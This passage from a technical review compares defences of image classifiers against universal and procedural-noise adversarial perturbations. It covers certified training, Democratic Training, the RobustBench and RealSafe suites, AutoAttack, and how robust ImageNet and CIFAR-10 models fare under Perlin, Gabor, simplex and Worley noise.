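The low scores in the first three rows mean only that the checker could not rule out a pattern that fools those networks almost every time, though such a pattern may not exist. For the CITRUS network, no pattern within the 8/255 budget, including any Perlin texture, can push accuracy on the test set below 39.9%.

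Clean accuracy is about 30 points lower with that guarantee than with universal training, although the gap is smaller at 2/255, where CITRUS reached 83.5% clean and 67.0% certified accuracy. Training for 8/255 took almost 20 hours on one graphics card, about five times as long as SABR. The networks had only seven layers, and the largest images came from TinyImageNet, where CITRUS reached 26.3% certified accuracy at just 1/255. Certified training is therefore still far from providing guarantees for full-size photographs at the usual budgets for universal noise.

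### Democratic Training

All the methods above train a network for a long time on attacked images. Democratic Training, from Sun and colleagues, instead repairs an existing network in minutes, using at most 5% of its training images and without computing any universal patterns.

It starts from an observation about the network's internal responses. Sun and colleagues convert the responses of a layer into shares $p_k$ that add up to 1, and compute their entropy:

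$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k .$$

Entropy is high when many neurons respond about equally and low when a few dominate. With four neurons, equal shares of the total response give an entropy of 1.39, while one share of 97% and three of 1% give 0.17. In the early layers, entropy was similar for clean images and images carrying a universal pattern. In the deep layers it was clearly lower with the pattern, falling from about 7.1 to 5.6 in ResNet-50. Sun and colleagues conclude that a few strong features from the pattern outweigh the many weaker ones from the image, which is how the method got its name.

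The repair takes a batch of clean images and changes each one in small steps, within the budget, to lower the entropy of a deep layer. It then adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathcal L(x_{\text{low}},y)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L(x,y),$$

where $x_{\text{low}}$ is the low-entropy version of image $x$ and $\alpha$ balances robustness against clean accuracy. This is close to PGD training, with one important difference. The inner attack lowers entropy instead of raising the classification loss, so it needs neither a universal pattern nor a target category.

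Sun and colleagues repaired seven networks and attacked each with eight patterns designed to produce a chosen wrong label. Repair reduced the attacks' average success rate from 79.4% to 2.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 12.6% to 69.3%, about 11 points below the repaired networks' clean accuracy. It lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points and took 19 minutes per network on average.

The attacker had made those patterns before the repair. Sun and colleagues then gave the attacker full access to six of the repaired networks to make new ones, with these results:

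| Network and dataset | Attack success before repair | After repair, old patterns | After repair, new patterns | Accuracy, old patterns | Accuracy, new patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.4% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 61.7% | 48.0% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 70.1% | 7.7% | 28.8% | 43.1% | 34.4% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4% | 0.4% | 5.8% | 54.9% | 49.1% |
| MobileNet, sign language | 99.7% | 0.4% | 17.4% | 89.4% | 65.5% |
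| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 | 84.2% | 1.8% | 40.9% | 71.5% | 38.5% |
| ResNet-50, satellite images | 78.4% | 4.8% | 36.9% | 78.6% | 55.9% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 3.1% | not tested | 86.0% | not tested |

The new patterns succeeded 23.6% of the time on average, and accuracy fell to 48.6%. Much of the protection therefore remains when an attacker knows the repaired weights, but the 2.8% figure applies only when the attacker does not know them.

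A second adaptive test casts doubt on the entropy explanation. Sun and colleagues designed patterns to fool ResNet-50 without lowering its entropy. One version left entropy at 7.07, almost the same as for clean images, and still succeeded 75.9% of the time on the unrepaired network. Universal attacks therefore commonly lower entropy, but they can succeed without doing so. The repaired network also resisted these patterns, which succeeded at most 0.1% of the time, so the repair seems to do more than correct low entropy. Sun and colleagues appear to have made the patterns on the unrepaired network, so this test is weaker than the one in the table.

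The repair also worked against patterns from four other algorithms, reducing their average success rates to between 0.9% and 2.9%. It was less reliable against noise larger than that used in training. A ResNet-50 repaired at 10/255 kept 61.7% accuracy against noise of that size but only 36.4% at 15/255.

Sun and colleagues compared their method with PGD fine-tuning, using the same number of images and attack steps. Fine-tuning with attacks aimed at the attacker's chosen label gave 46.4% accuracy under universal attack and lowered clean accuracy by 10 points. Fine-tuning with untargeted attacks gave 29.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 17 points. These results probably reflect the short training and small number of images, since full PGD training did far better in the tests by Shafahi and colleagues.

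TRADES reduced the attacker's success rate to 2.2% but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. DensePure, which purifies each image several times with a diffusion model and takes a vote, reduced the success rate to 1.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. Sun and colleagues also report about 80% accuracy under attack for both methods. That cannot be an average over the same networks, because their clean accuracy would be only about 70% after such losses. Democratic Training's better-supported advantage is therefore its smaller loss of clean accuracy.

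Untargeted attacks are the closest comparison to procedural noise, because Perlin patterns mostly spread their errors over many categories. Democratic Training did less well against these attacks. The share of labels they changed fell from 90.7% to 30.0% on average across six networks, but only to 55.9% on VGG-19, where untargeted patterns caused no clear drop in entropy.

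## What do shared suites of defended models measure?

Shared suites of defended models mostly measure how well a classifier withstands perturbations computed separately for each image, at a single small budget. RobustBench, the most widely used suite, allows changes of up to 4/255 on ImageNet, while the main studies of procedural noise use budgets up to about 12/255 or 16/255. Its entry rules also exclude most purifiers, so its rankings cannot show whether cleaning the image works better than using a robust model.

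### Why researchers built them

Researchers who test their own defences often overstate them. *RoBIC* (2021) calls it a cliché that no two papers give the same statistics for the same attack on the same model and images. An attack's strength depends heavily on its settings, which researchers rarely publish, so a defence may look strong only because its developers chose settings that weaken the attack.

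In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) re-tested dozens of published CIFAR-10 defences and found that several had much lower robust accuracy than their developers reported. One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest responses in each layer of the network. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but a standard set of attacks reduced that to 18.5%, and repeating one of those attacks from 30 random starts reduced it to 7.4%. Four other defences on the RobustBench leaderboard score between 0% and 1.4%, hardly better than no defence, and two of those appeared at leading conferences.

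### RealSafe and ARES

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. Its testing platform became known as RealSafe and later as ARES. Three of the ImageNet models are an ordinary Inception v3 with a preprocessing defence in front: JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, or random resizing and padding. Other researchers had already broken these defences, but Dong and colleagues wanted to see how they behaved against different kinds of attacker. For the white-box tests, they adapted the attacks to each defence, using a stand-in gradient for rounding steps and an averaged gradient for random ones.

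These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The white-box and transferred attacks take repeated gradient steps, and the query attack estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. Random self-ensemble adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions.

| Defence | Clean | White-box attack | Transferred attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% |
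| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 3.2% | 58.9% | 2.1% |
| Random self-ensemble | 86.1% | 23.5% | 60.0% | 79.7% |
| PGD training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 65.5% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 72.2% | 66.7% |

Adversarial training gave by far the best protection against white-box attacks. Random self-ensemble did best against the query attack, probably because its random answers make the attacker's estimates less accurate. A stronger query attack cut its score to 48.6%.

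The transferred attack is the closest to procedural noise, because it is not adapted to the defence. JPEG compression did not help against it, and accuracy fell 22 points from the clean level, as it did for the undefended network. But the attack was weak, because Dong and colleagues computed it on the TRADES model (and on the PGD-trained model when attacking TRADES itself). Croce and colleagues later found that perturbations made on robust models transfer poorly to ordinary ones, so the undefended network's 70.3% accuracy under this attack probably overstates its robustness.

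Dong and colleagues argue against judging a defence by its accuracy at one budget, and plot two curves instead. One shows accuracy against the budget. For each image $i$, a search finds the smallest budget $\varepsilon_i^*$ at which the attack succeeds, counting an image that the model already gets wrong as zero. The curve is then

$$A(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{i:\ \varepsilon_i^*>\varepsilon\}\big| ,$$

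the share of the $N$ images that still resist at budget $\varepsilon$. The other curve fixes the budget and shows accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. Two defences may both end at 0%, one after 10 steps and the other after 100, and only this curve would separate them.

TRADES beat PGD training at a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but did worse at 0.15 (about 38/255), so a ranking made at one budget can be wrong at another.

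Croce and colleagues object that the suite left out some of the best defences and attacks of the time, and that a few of its scores were higher than in the original papers. The suite's attacks seem to have been a little weak. On what appear to be the same two networks, RobustBench's standard test gives 44.0% for PGD training and 53.1% for TRADES, about four points below the white-box figures in the table.

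The later version, ARES-Bench, has no preprocessing defences. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) used it in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* to compare 55 ImageNet models with different architectures and training. They kept the curves and added seven datasets of unusual pictures, such as sketches, odd viewpoints, and photographs with synthetic fog or blur. Two earlier studies had disagreed over whether transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, and Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to the different budgets the studies used. In their own tests, adversarial training worked much better on transformers, and the best design, the Swin Transformer, kept more than 60% accuracy at 4/255.

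### RobustBench and AutoAttack

RobustBench combines a public leaderboard with the Model Zoo, a collection of robust models that anyone can download and run with a few lines of code. It tests models against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. It has separate rankings for changes with a Euclidean limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and for common image corruptions. The organisers normally run the tests themselves rather than rely on developers' figures.

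The standard test is AutoAttack. Its settings are fixed, so nobody can weaken it by choosing a bad step size. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

1. APGD with cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It tries to raise the usual classification loss.
2. Targeted APGD works in the same way but aims for particular wrong categories and uses a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
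3. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that moves the image into a chosen wrong category.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring it closer to an error.

Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks, and the robust accuracy is the share of all images still classified correctly at the end. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves FAB out of its tests because it was not effective against the models involved.

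The special loss deals with one form of gradient masking. A network can multiply all its scores by 1,000 without changing a single prediction, but the cross-entropy loss may then become so flat that its gradient rounds to zero. For a wrong category $t$, targeted APGD instead raises

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)} ,$$

where $z_y$ is the score for the true category, $z_t$ the score for the target, and $z_{(k)}$ the $k$-th highest score. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged.

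AutoAttack can miss perturbations, so its result is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. The software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, a sign of gradient masking. The organisers also accept results from stronger attacks, and the leaderboard ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy known for it.

### Which defences the rules keep out

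A model can join the RobustBench leaderboard only if its gradients are generally non-zero, it always gives the same output for the same image, and it does not solve an optimisation problem for each image. Croce and colleagues explain that defences which break these rules usually make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They add that testing these defences properly takes an attack designed for each one. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* calls such tests valuable but very time-consuming and impossible to standardise.

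Applied to the preprocessing defences covered so far, the rules would have these effects:

| Defence | Eligible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, bilateral filter | yes | fixed calculation with a usable gradient |
| U-Net denoiser with fixed weights | yes | the same |
| JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction | no | rounding makes the gradient zero |
| Random resizing and padding | no | random output |
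| Diffusion purification | no | random output |
| Total-variation minimisation, Defense-GAN | no | optimisation for each image |

The ban on randomness matters most here because it excludes diffusion purifiers, the strongest cleaning method in the tests on universal noise. Ordinary denoising networks are eligible, but the top-ranked entries are all adversarially trained models or additions to them. The absence of diffusion purifiers doesn't imply that they would do badly, but it does mean that readers cannot use the rankings to compare them with robust models.

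Such a comparison can mislead. DiffPure's original CIFAR-10 score of 70.6% would put it sixth on the April 2026 leaderboard, but the later figure of about 46% would put it 78th.

RobustBench exempts defences with provable guarantees, such as randomised smoothing, from its general criticism of randomness. But their certified accuracy is not directly comparable with an AutoAttack score, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and an AutoAttack score is an upper bound.

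### The leading scores in 2026

As of April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leader had 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.7% clean accuracy. It is a very large convolutional network trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked it first in June. The original PGD-trained network from 2017 has 44.0% robust accuracy.

The second-placed entry had briefly looked better. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a way to modify a finished robust model by suppressing small variations in its internal responses, on the theory that these carry much of the attack and little useful information. Under AutoAttack, the modification raised the leader's score to 75.3%. An attack that used a stand-in gradient for the new step then cut it to 73.1%, slightly below the score of the unmodified model. The same thing happened to two other additions on the leaderboard:

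| Addition to a robust model | Score without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading model | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse, on another convolutional network | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

A neural ODE block replaces a fixed stack of layers with a continuous process that the computer solves step by step. In all three cases, AutoAttack measured a gain in robustness that disappeared under a better attack. Denoisers placed in front of robust classifiers failed in much the same way, so a small improvement from any such add-on is doubtful until someone has tested the add-on with an attack designed for it.

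The ImageNet record needs the same caution. *MeanSparse* reports 62.1% robust accuracy at 4/255 for a modified Swin-L, a large Swin Transformer, up from 59.6% before the change. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists the modified model at only 58.9%, probably because a stronger attack has corrected this score too. The best dependable figure is therefore about 60%.

Small differences between ImageNet scores may also come from the choice of images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report 62.3% for the ARES Swin-L without MeanSparse, measured on 1,000 random images. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about plus or minus three points.

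### What robust models give up on clean images

Leaderboards list clean accuracy but rarely show how much an ordinary model would have scored. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, worked out this difference for all 186 robust models in four RobustBench rankings. The last column uses an ordinary model with the same architecture, or a closely related one where no figure was available:

| Ranking | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Points below the best ordinary model | Points below an ordinary model of similar design |
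|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories. No robust model matched the best ordinary model in any ranking.

Comparing robust models with ordinary models of similar design is a fairer way to measure how much accuracy is lost to robustness. The best ordinary ImageNet model, at 91.0%, is CoCa, a large model trained on both images and text, and much of its lead is unrelated to adversarial training. About half of all the pairs use related architectures rather than the same one, but every ImageNet pair matches exactly, so the 8.5-point difference there is the most reliable of these figures.

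The measured loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the baseline. The CIFAR-10 leader is 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network on RobustBench's own list, but 5.8 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. Among ImageNet models, mean clean accuracy rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

Whether a robust model's lower accuracy on clean images is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that a robust ImageNet model is 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary one on clean images but loses no accuracy under procedural noise, and that the noise lowers the ordinary model's accuracy by 35 points, as the median Perlin pattern did for Inception v3. The robust model then makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 24% of the images carry the noise.

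### How the budgets compare with procedural noise

| Suite or study | Images | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 |
| RobustBench | ImageNet | 4/255 |
| Dong and colleagues, attack-strength curves | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 |
| Dong and colleagues, attack-strength curves | ImageNet | 16/255 |
| Yan and colleagues, procedural noise | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | up to about 12/255 |
| Co and colleagues, procedural noise | ImageNet | up to 16/255 |

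On ImageNet, the strongest procedural noise in these studies changes pixels three or four times as much as RobustBench allows. The older RealSafe suite is closer to that strength, because three of its ImageNet models come from methods intended for perturbations of 16/255. One of them, the feature-denoising network, did best of the suite's ImageNet models under white-box attack.

Robustness to per-image attacks extends to universal noise only at the same perturbation budget. A leaderboard score therefore gives an approximate minimum for accuracy under procedural noise at 4/255, but not at 12/255 or 16/255.

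Robust accuracy falls quickly as the perturbation budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for small networks trained in different ways. PGD training scored 47.0% at 8/255, 33.3% at 12/255 and 22.3% at 16/255. FreeAT, a form of adversarial training that takes less compute, scored 40.2% at 8/255, 28.0% at 12/255 and 0.0% at 16/255. Procedural noise should do much less harm than these per-image attacks, but from these scores alone, a PGD-trained network's accuracy under procedural noise at 16/255 could be anywhere from about 22% to roughly its clean accuracy.

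The ranking may also change, because a leaderboard at 4/255 favours models trained for that perturbation size. The feature-denoising network in RealSafe has 64.3% clean accuracy, so it could never score above that on RobustBench, yet it might withstand a texture at 16/255 better than a model ranked far above it.

AutoAttack searches for the worst perturbation, but the suite *PRBench* (2025) measures probabilistic robustness, which is how often a model withstands random perturbations. Procedural noise falls between worst-case and random perturbations, so neither kind of score measures robustness to it directly.

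Liu and colleagues found that adversarially trained models rely more on low frequencies and shape than ordinary models do. This should help against fine noise, but broad Gabor bands are also low-frequency. Their adversarially trained ImageNet models did worse than ordinary ones on most of the datasets of unusual images. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Croce and colleagues found that robust models generally did better than ordinary ones on images with blur, noise and other common corruptions. A good AutoAttack score therefore doesn't reliably predict performance on unfamiliar kinds of image.

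A model can score highly and still classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images that pairs of robust ImageNet models classified differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two models' categories. The choices of 17 other models from RobustBench matched a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because these images were built to cause disagreement.

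Models from the Model Zoo can be tested directly against universal noise with much less computation than the leaderboard's own test requires. Wang and colleagues needed 5.4 hours on a data-centre graphics processor to run AutoAttack on 1,000 images with the modified Swin-L. Testing the same model on one Perlin pattern takes a single classification per image. Repeating the test at several budgets would give the kind of curve that Dong and colleagues recommend.

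## How do ready-made robust models fare against procedural noise?

Networks trained on strong per-image attacks lose almost no accuracy to procedural noise in the published tests, while most other ready-made defences still lose a lot. Yan and colleagues found that a feature-denoising network scored about 63% on ImageNet whichever texture they added, and that a PGD-trained network scored 85% or 86% on CIFAR-10. But the feature-denoising network scores only 64% even on clean ImageNet pictures. Yan and colleagues also used only one or two settings for each kind of noise. Co and colleagues tried thousands of patterns and judged the one robust model they tested much less favourably.

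### The ImageNet models

Yan and colleagues downloaded the eight ImageNet models in the RealSafe suite and added noise at about 12/255. The clean accuracies below come from Dong and colleagues, who measured them on 1,000 pictures. The other columns show accuracy with noise:

| Model | Clean | Gabor | Perlin | Simplex (4D) | Worley (50 points) | Worley (100 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, no defence | 78.0% | 57.9% | 53.4% | 73.3% | 32.9% | 32.3% |
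| Ensemble adversarial training | 73.5% | 62.4% | 64.7% | 71.5% | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| Feature denoising | 64.3% | 63.0% | 63.4% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 49.0% | 46.0% | 46.2% | 45.8% | 38.6% | 46.2% |
| JPEG compression | 77.3% | 55.8% | 55.5% | 70.4% | 33.1% | 34.4% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 61.8% | 53.4% | 55.4% | 67.6% | 44.0% | 45.3% |
| Random resizing and padding | 77.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 68.9% | 30.5% | 31.9% |
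| RandMix | 52.4% | 34.3% | 41.3% | 49.3% | 32.6% | 35.8% |

Adversarial logit pairing is adversarial training with an extra term that rewards similar scores for the clean and attacked versions of a picture. RandMix rounds pixel values in a partly random way.

Taking the clean figures from another paper is a little risky, but Yan and colleagues' results with Gaussian noise provide a check, because that noise does little harm. With it, Inception v3 scored 78.0% and the feature-denoising network 64.2%, almost exactly their clean accuracies. Bit-depth reduction, however, scored higher with Gaussian noise (65.8%) and simplex noise than Dong and colleagues found on clean pictures. The two set-ups must therefore differ, and we can't tell from these figures how much accuracy it lost.

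The feature-denoising network lost at most 1.3 points to any procedural texture. Ensemble adversarial training lost 9 points to Perlin noise, 11 to Gabor noise and 18–21 to Worley noise. It still scored higher than feature denoising on Perlin and simplex noise because it started 9 points higher. Adversarial logit pairing lost only about 3 points to Perlin and Gabor noise, but the undefended network outscored it on both.

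Feature denoising is 13.7 percentage points less accurate than the undefended Inception v3 on clean pictures and 31 points more accurate under 100-point Worley noise. It therefore makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 31% of pictures carry that noise. For Perlin noise, the threshold is 58%. Ensemble adversarial training loses less accuracy on clean pictures, so its thresholds are lower, at 16% for Worley noise and 28% for Perlin noise. The feature-denoising network has a different design from Inception v3, so its lower clean accuracy may not be entirely due to the defence.

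The undefended Inception v3 is a direct baseline for the three preprocessing defences. JPEG changed accuracy by about two points or less on Gabor, Perlin and Worley noise, and sometimes lowered it. Random resizing lowered accuracy on every texture. Bit-depth reduction raised it by 11 to 13 points on Worley noise, for no obvious reason, but lowered it by more than 4 points on Gabor noise.

### An inconsistency in the simplex results

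The simplex results are little evidence for or against any of these defences, because the noise hardly affected the undefended network. They are also the results that conflict with Yan and colleagues' attack experiment, in which 2D simplex noise gave Inception v3 an error rate of about 49%, compared with only 27% in the RealSafe test.

The 22-point gap is too large to be explained by the different numbers of pictures. For six of the eight models, every simplex score is an exact multiple of 0.1%, so these scores probably come from 1,000 pictures, while the attack experiment used 50,000. A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three points.

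The two experiments also ran Inception v3 in different software, but that made little difference to the Worley results. The simplex pattern itself probably differed between them, perhaps in contrast.

### The CIFAR-10 models

Simplex noise did much more damage on CIFAR-10. The table compares accuracy under noise of about 12/255 with the results that Dong and colleagues got from a white-box attack at 8/255:

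| Model | Clean | White-box attack | Gabor | Perlin | Simplex (4D) | Worley (100 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, no defence | 92.6% | 0.0% | 76.2% | 63.3% | 48.0% | 51.6% |
| PGD training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 85.2% | 85.5% | 86.2% | 86.0% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 83.1% | 83.0% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Random self-ensemble | 86.1% | 23.5% | 83.8% | 85.4% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Certified training | 66.3% | 34.3% | 65.2% | 65.8% | 65.9% | 65.9% |
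| Adaptive diversity promoting | 94.1% | 12.2% | 82.6% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 69.8% |
| DeepDefense | 79.7% | 0.0% | 61.4% | 52.8% | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 3.2% | 66.9% | 56.7% | 41.4% | 43.7% |

PGD training, TRADES, random self-ensemble and certified training each lost less than 2.5 points to every procedural texture. PGD training looks the best of the four against these textures. It scored higher than TRADES on every one, mostly because it scores higher on clean pictures. However, TRADES withstood the white-box attack better.

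This protection extends to noise stronger than the attacks used in training. PGD training and TRADES used attacks at 8/255. The certified network trained at only 2/255, a sixth of the noise's strength, yet lost only about a point of accuracy, although its low clean accuracy makes it a poor choice.

On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression scored 4 to 9 points below the undefended ResNet-56 on all seven procedural patterns. It scored 88.6% with Gaussian noise, which makes its clean score unreliable for the same reason as bit-depth reduction's clean score on ImageNet.

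The evidence for ensembles is mixed, although Yan and colleagues conclude that adversarial training and ensembles both work. Adaptive diversity promoting, which trains several networks to make different mistakes and combines their answers, lost 12 to 33 points. Random self-ensemble did far better, so its protection may come from the random noise inside the network rather than from averaging several predictions. Its white-box score was 23.5%, which shows that a model can withstand these textures and still be easy to attack.

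### Why the accuracy stays so level

Yan and colleagues explain the success of adversarial training by a limit on how fast a network's output can change. Let $L$ be the smallest number for which

$$|f(x+s)-f(x)|\le L\,\|s\|$$

holds for small changes $s$ near a picture $x$. Adversarial training penalises steep gradients, which should keep $L$ small. If $L$ is small enough, no pattern of a given size can move the scores far enough to change the label, whether it consists of stripes, cells or dots.

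The results for feature denoising and PGD training fit this explanation well. Yan and colleagues also cite ensemble adversarial training as support, but that model lost 2 points to 4D simplex noise and 21 points to 50-point Worley noise, so its output can evidently still change quickly in some directions. They did not measure $L$ for any model, which would have been a more direct test.

### Optimised patterns on the same models

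Yan and colleagues also tested the ImageNet models with universal patterns optimised on other networks. The four in this table came from VGG-19. One version of GD-UAP used real pictures, one used only the range of their pixel values, and one used no data:

| Model | Clean | Fast Feature Fool | GD-UAP, no data | GD-UAP, pixel range | GD-UAP, real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, no defence | 78.0% | 56.9% | 56.4% | 44.6% | 40.5% |
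| Ensemble adversarial training | 73.5% | 58.5% | 57.2% | 52.3% | 49.4% |
| Feature denoising | 64.3% | 44.2% | 44.4% | 42.9% | 43.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.3% | 58.4% | 57.6% | 46.4% | 41.1% |

Yan and colleagues are too generous in calling JPEG compression and ensemble adversarial training effective against these patterns. JPEG raised accuracy by less than two points in each case. Ensemble adversarial training raised it by 8 or 9 points against the two strongest patterns but by less than two against the others. Against an original UAP made on GoogLeNet, the network trained this way scored 62.2%, slightly below the undefended network's 63.3%.

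The feature-denoising results are the most surprising. Procedural noise barely affected the network, but each of these patterns lowered its score by about 20 points and the GoogLeNet one by 16. On three of the five patterns it scored well below the undefended Inception v3. It is hard to see why patterns made for VGG-19 do so much harm to a network trained to resist attacks at 16/255.

Something in the set-up, such as the way the program resized the pictures, may have lowered every score for this model. The losses are suspiciously similar, and adversarial logit pairing also lost 15 to 23 points. Testing clean pictures in the same set-up would show whether this happened. If the losses are real, good results on procedural textures do not guarantee good results on optimised universal patterns, even when the attacker made those patterns for a different network.

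### One pattern against a thousand

Co and colleagues tested an Inception ResNet v2 fine-tuned with ensemble adversarial training. Its error rate on clean images was 20.1%, the same as before fine-tuning. A single Perlin noise pattern at 16/255 caused an error rate of 58.2% on the original network and 45.9% on the fine-tuned one.

When the attacker could choose from 1,000 Perlin patterns for each picture, the error rates were 87.0% without ensemble adversarial training and 79.4% with it. With 1,000 Gabor patterns, the rates were 81.1% and 72.7%. Co and colleagues concluded that the training had not significantly reduced the damage.

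This sounds like a contradiction of Yan and colleagues, who report that ensemble adversarial training degrades little except under Worley noise. Converting all the results to accuracy shows that the two studies largely agree about single patterns:

| Test | No defence, clean | No defence, with noise | Ensemble-trained, clean | Ensemble-trained, with noise | Gain under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
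| Yan and colleagues, one Perlin setting, 12/255 | 78.0% | 53.4% | 73.5% | 64.7% | 11.3 points |
| Co and colleagues, one Perlin pattern, 16/255 | 79.9% | 41.8% | 79.9% | 54.1% | 12.3 points |
| Co and colleagues, any of 1,000 Perlin patterns, 16/255 | 79.9% | 13.0% | 79.9% | 20.6% | 7.6 points |
| Co and colleagues, any of 1,000 Gabor patterns, 16/255 | 79.9% | 18.9% | 79.9% | 27.3% | 8.4 points |

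Against a single Perlin pattern, the training gained 11 or 12 points in both studies, but the remaining damage differed. The ensemble-trained model still lost 9 points in Yan and colleagues' test and 26 in the single-pattern test by Co and colleagues, who used stronger noise and one of their most harmful patterns.

Yan and colleagues' Perlin setting was probably fairly weak. It caused 46.6% errors on Inception v3, against 57.7% for the median pattern that Co and colleagues tried. Yan and colleagues' smaller budget explains some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

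The figures for 1,000 patterns are for a more powerful attacker than one who adds the same texture to every picture. Even so, about a fifth of all pictures survived every Perlin pattern on the ensemble-trained network, compared with an eighth on the original. The gain is larger if an error counts only when the true category is outside the network's top five guesses. Ensemble training then cut the error rate from 66.4% to 53.6% for Perlin noise and from 56.3% to 44.1% for Gabor noise.

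### Why broad patterns get through

Ensemble adversarial training protects better against thin bands than against broad ones. Co and colleagues found that the correlation between wide Gabor bands and errors was strongest, at 0.90, on the ensemble-trained network. The training partly blocked the thin-banded Perlin patterns that did most harm to undefended networks, but the trained network was more vulnerable to broad-banded ones.

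Co and colleagues suggest that the attacks used in training consisted mostly of fine noise, so the network never learned to handle broad noise. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) supports this with optimised attacks. When the attacker kept only the low frequencies, leading ImageNet defences of the time became roughly as vulnerable as undefended networks. These defences included adversarially trained models and winning entries from a 2017 competition. The same restriction gave the attacker no advantage against undefended networks, which are also vulnerable to fine noise. The paper concludes that the defences depended on the noise being fine, and notes that people can see the low-frequency patterns at 16/255.

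This casts doubt on the better scores for ensemble adversarial training in Yan and colleagues' table. Their Gabor stripes repeated every 8 pixels, and their Perlin settings should also have produced many thin bands, which this training handles best. With broad Gabor bands, the 62% accuracy could be considerably lower.

The Worley noise results fit the same pattern. The undefended Inception v3 scored about the same on both versions, but the model with ensemble adversarial training scored 3 points lower on the 50-point version, which has larger cells, than on the other, and the model with adversarial logit pairing scored nearly 8 points lower. This is weak evidence, because the points are placed at random and a different draw might have given different results.

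Feature denoising scored 63.3% on both versions, probably because once a network in PGD training resists fine noise, the attack can switch to broad noise, which the network must then learn to resist too. Ensemble adversarial training relies partly on attacks made on fixed networks, and those attacks cannot adapt this way. Running 1,000 Gabor patterns of different widths on the feature-denoising network would test this explanation.

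### Newer robust models

The models in these two studies date from 2019 or earlier, and robust models have improved greatly since. The textures are still used in testing. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists Perlin, simplex and Worley noise among the patterns that can help simulate bad weather and sensor faults in virtual driving tests.

Newer robust ImageNet models are much more accurate on clean images. By Bunzel's count, those published in 2024 averaged 77.4% clean accuracy, 13 points more than the feature-denoising network. If such a model lost as little accuracy to procedural noise as that network did, it would score about 76% on every texture, well above anything in Yan and colleagues' table except on simplex noise.

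It is uncertain whether newer models would lose so little, because those on RobustBench's ImageNet list are usually trained against changes of about 4/255, while the feature-denoising network was trained against changes of 16/255. The CIFAR-10 results are encouraging, since models with PGD training at 8/255 and certified training at 2/255 both held up against noise at 12/255. But CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the tests again used only one or two settings for each kind of noise.

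## Does a defence trained on one kind of attack stop other kinds?

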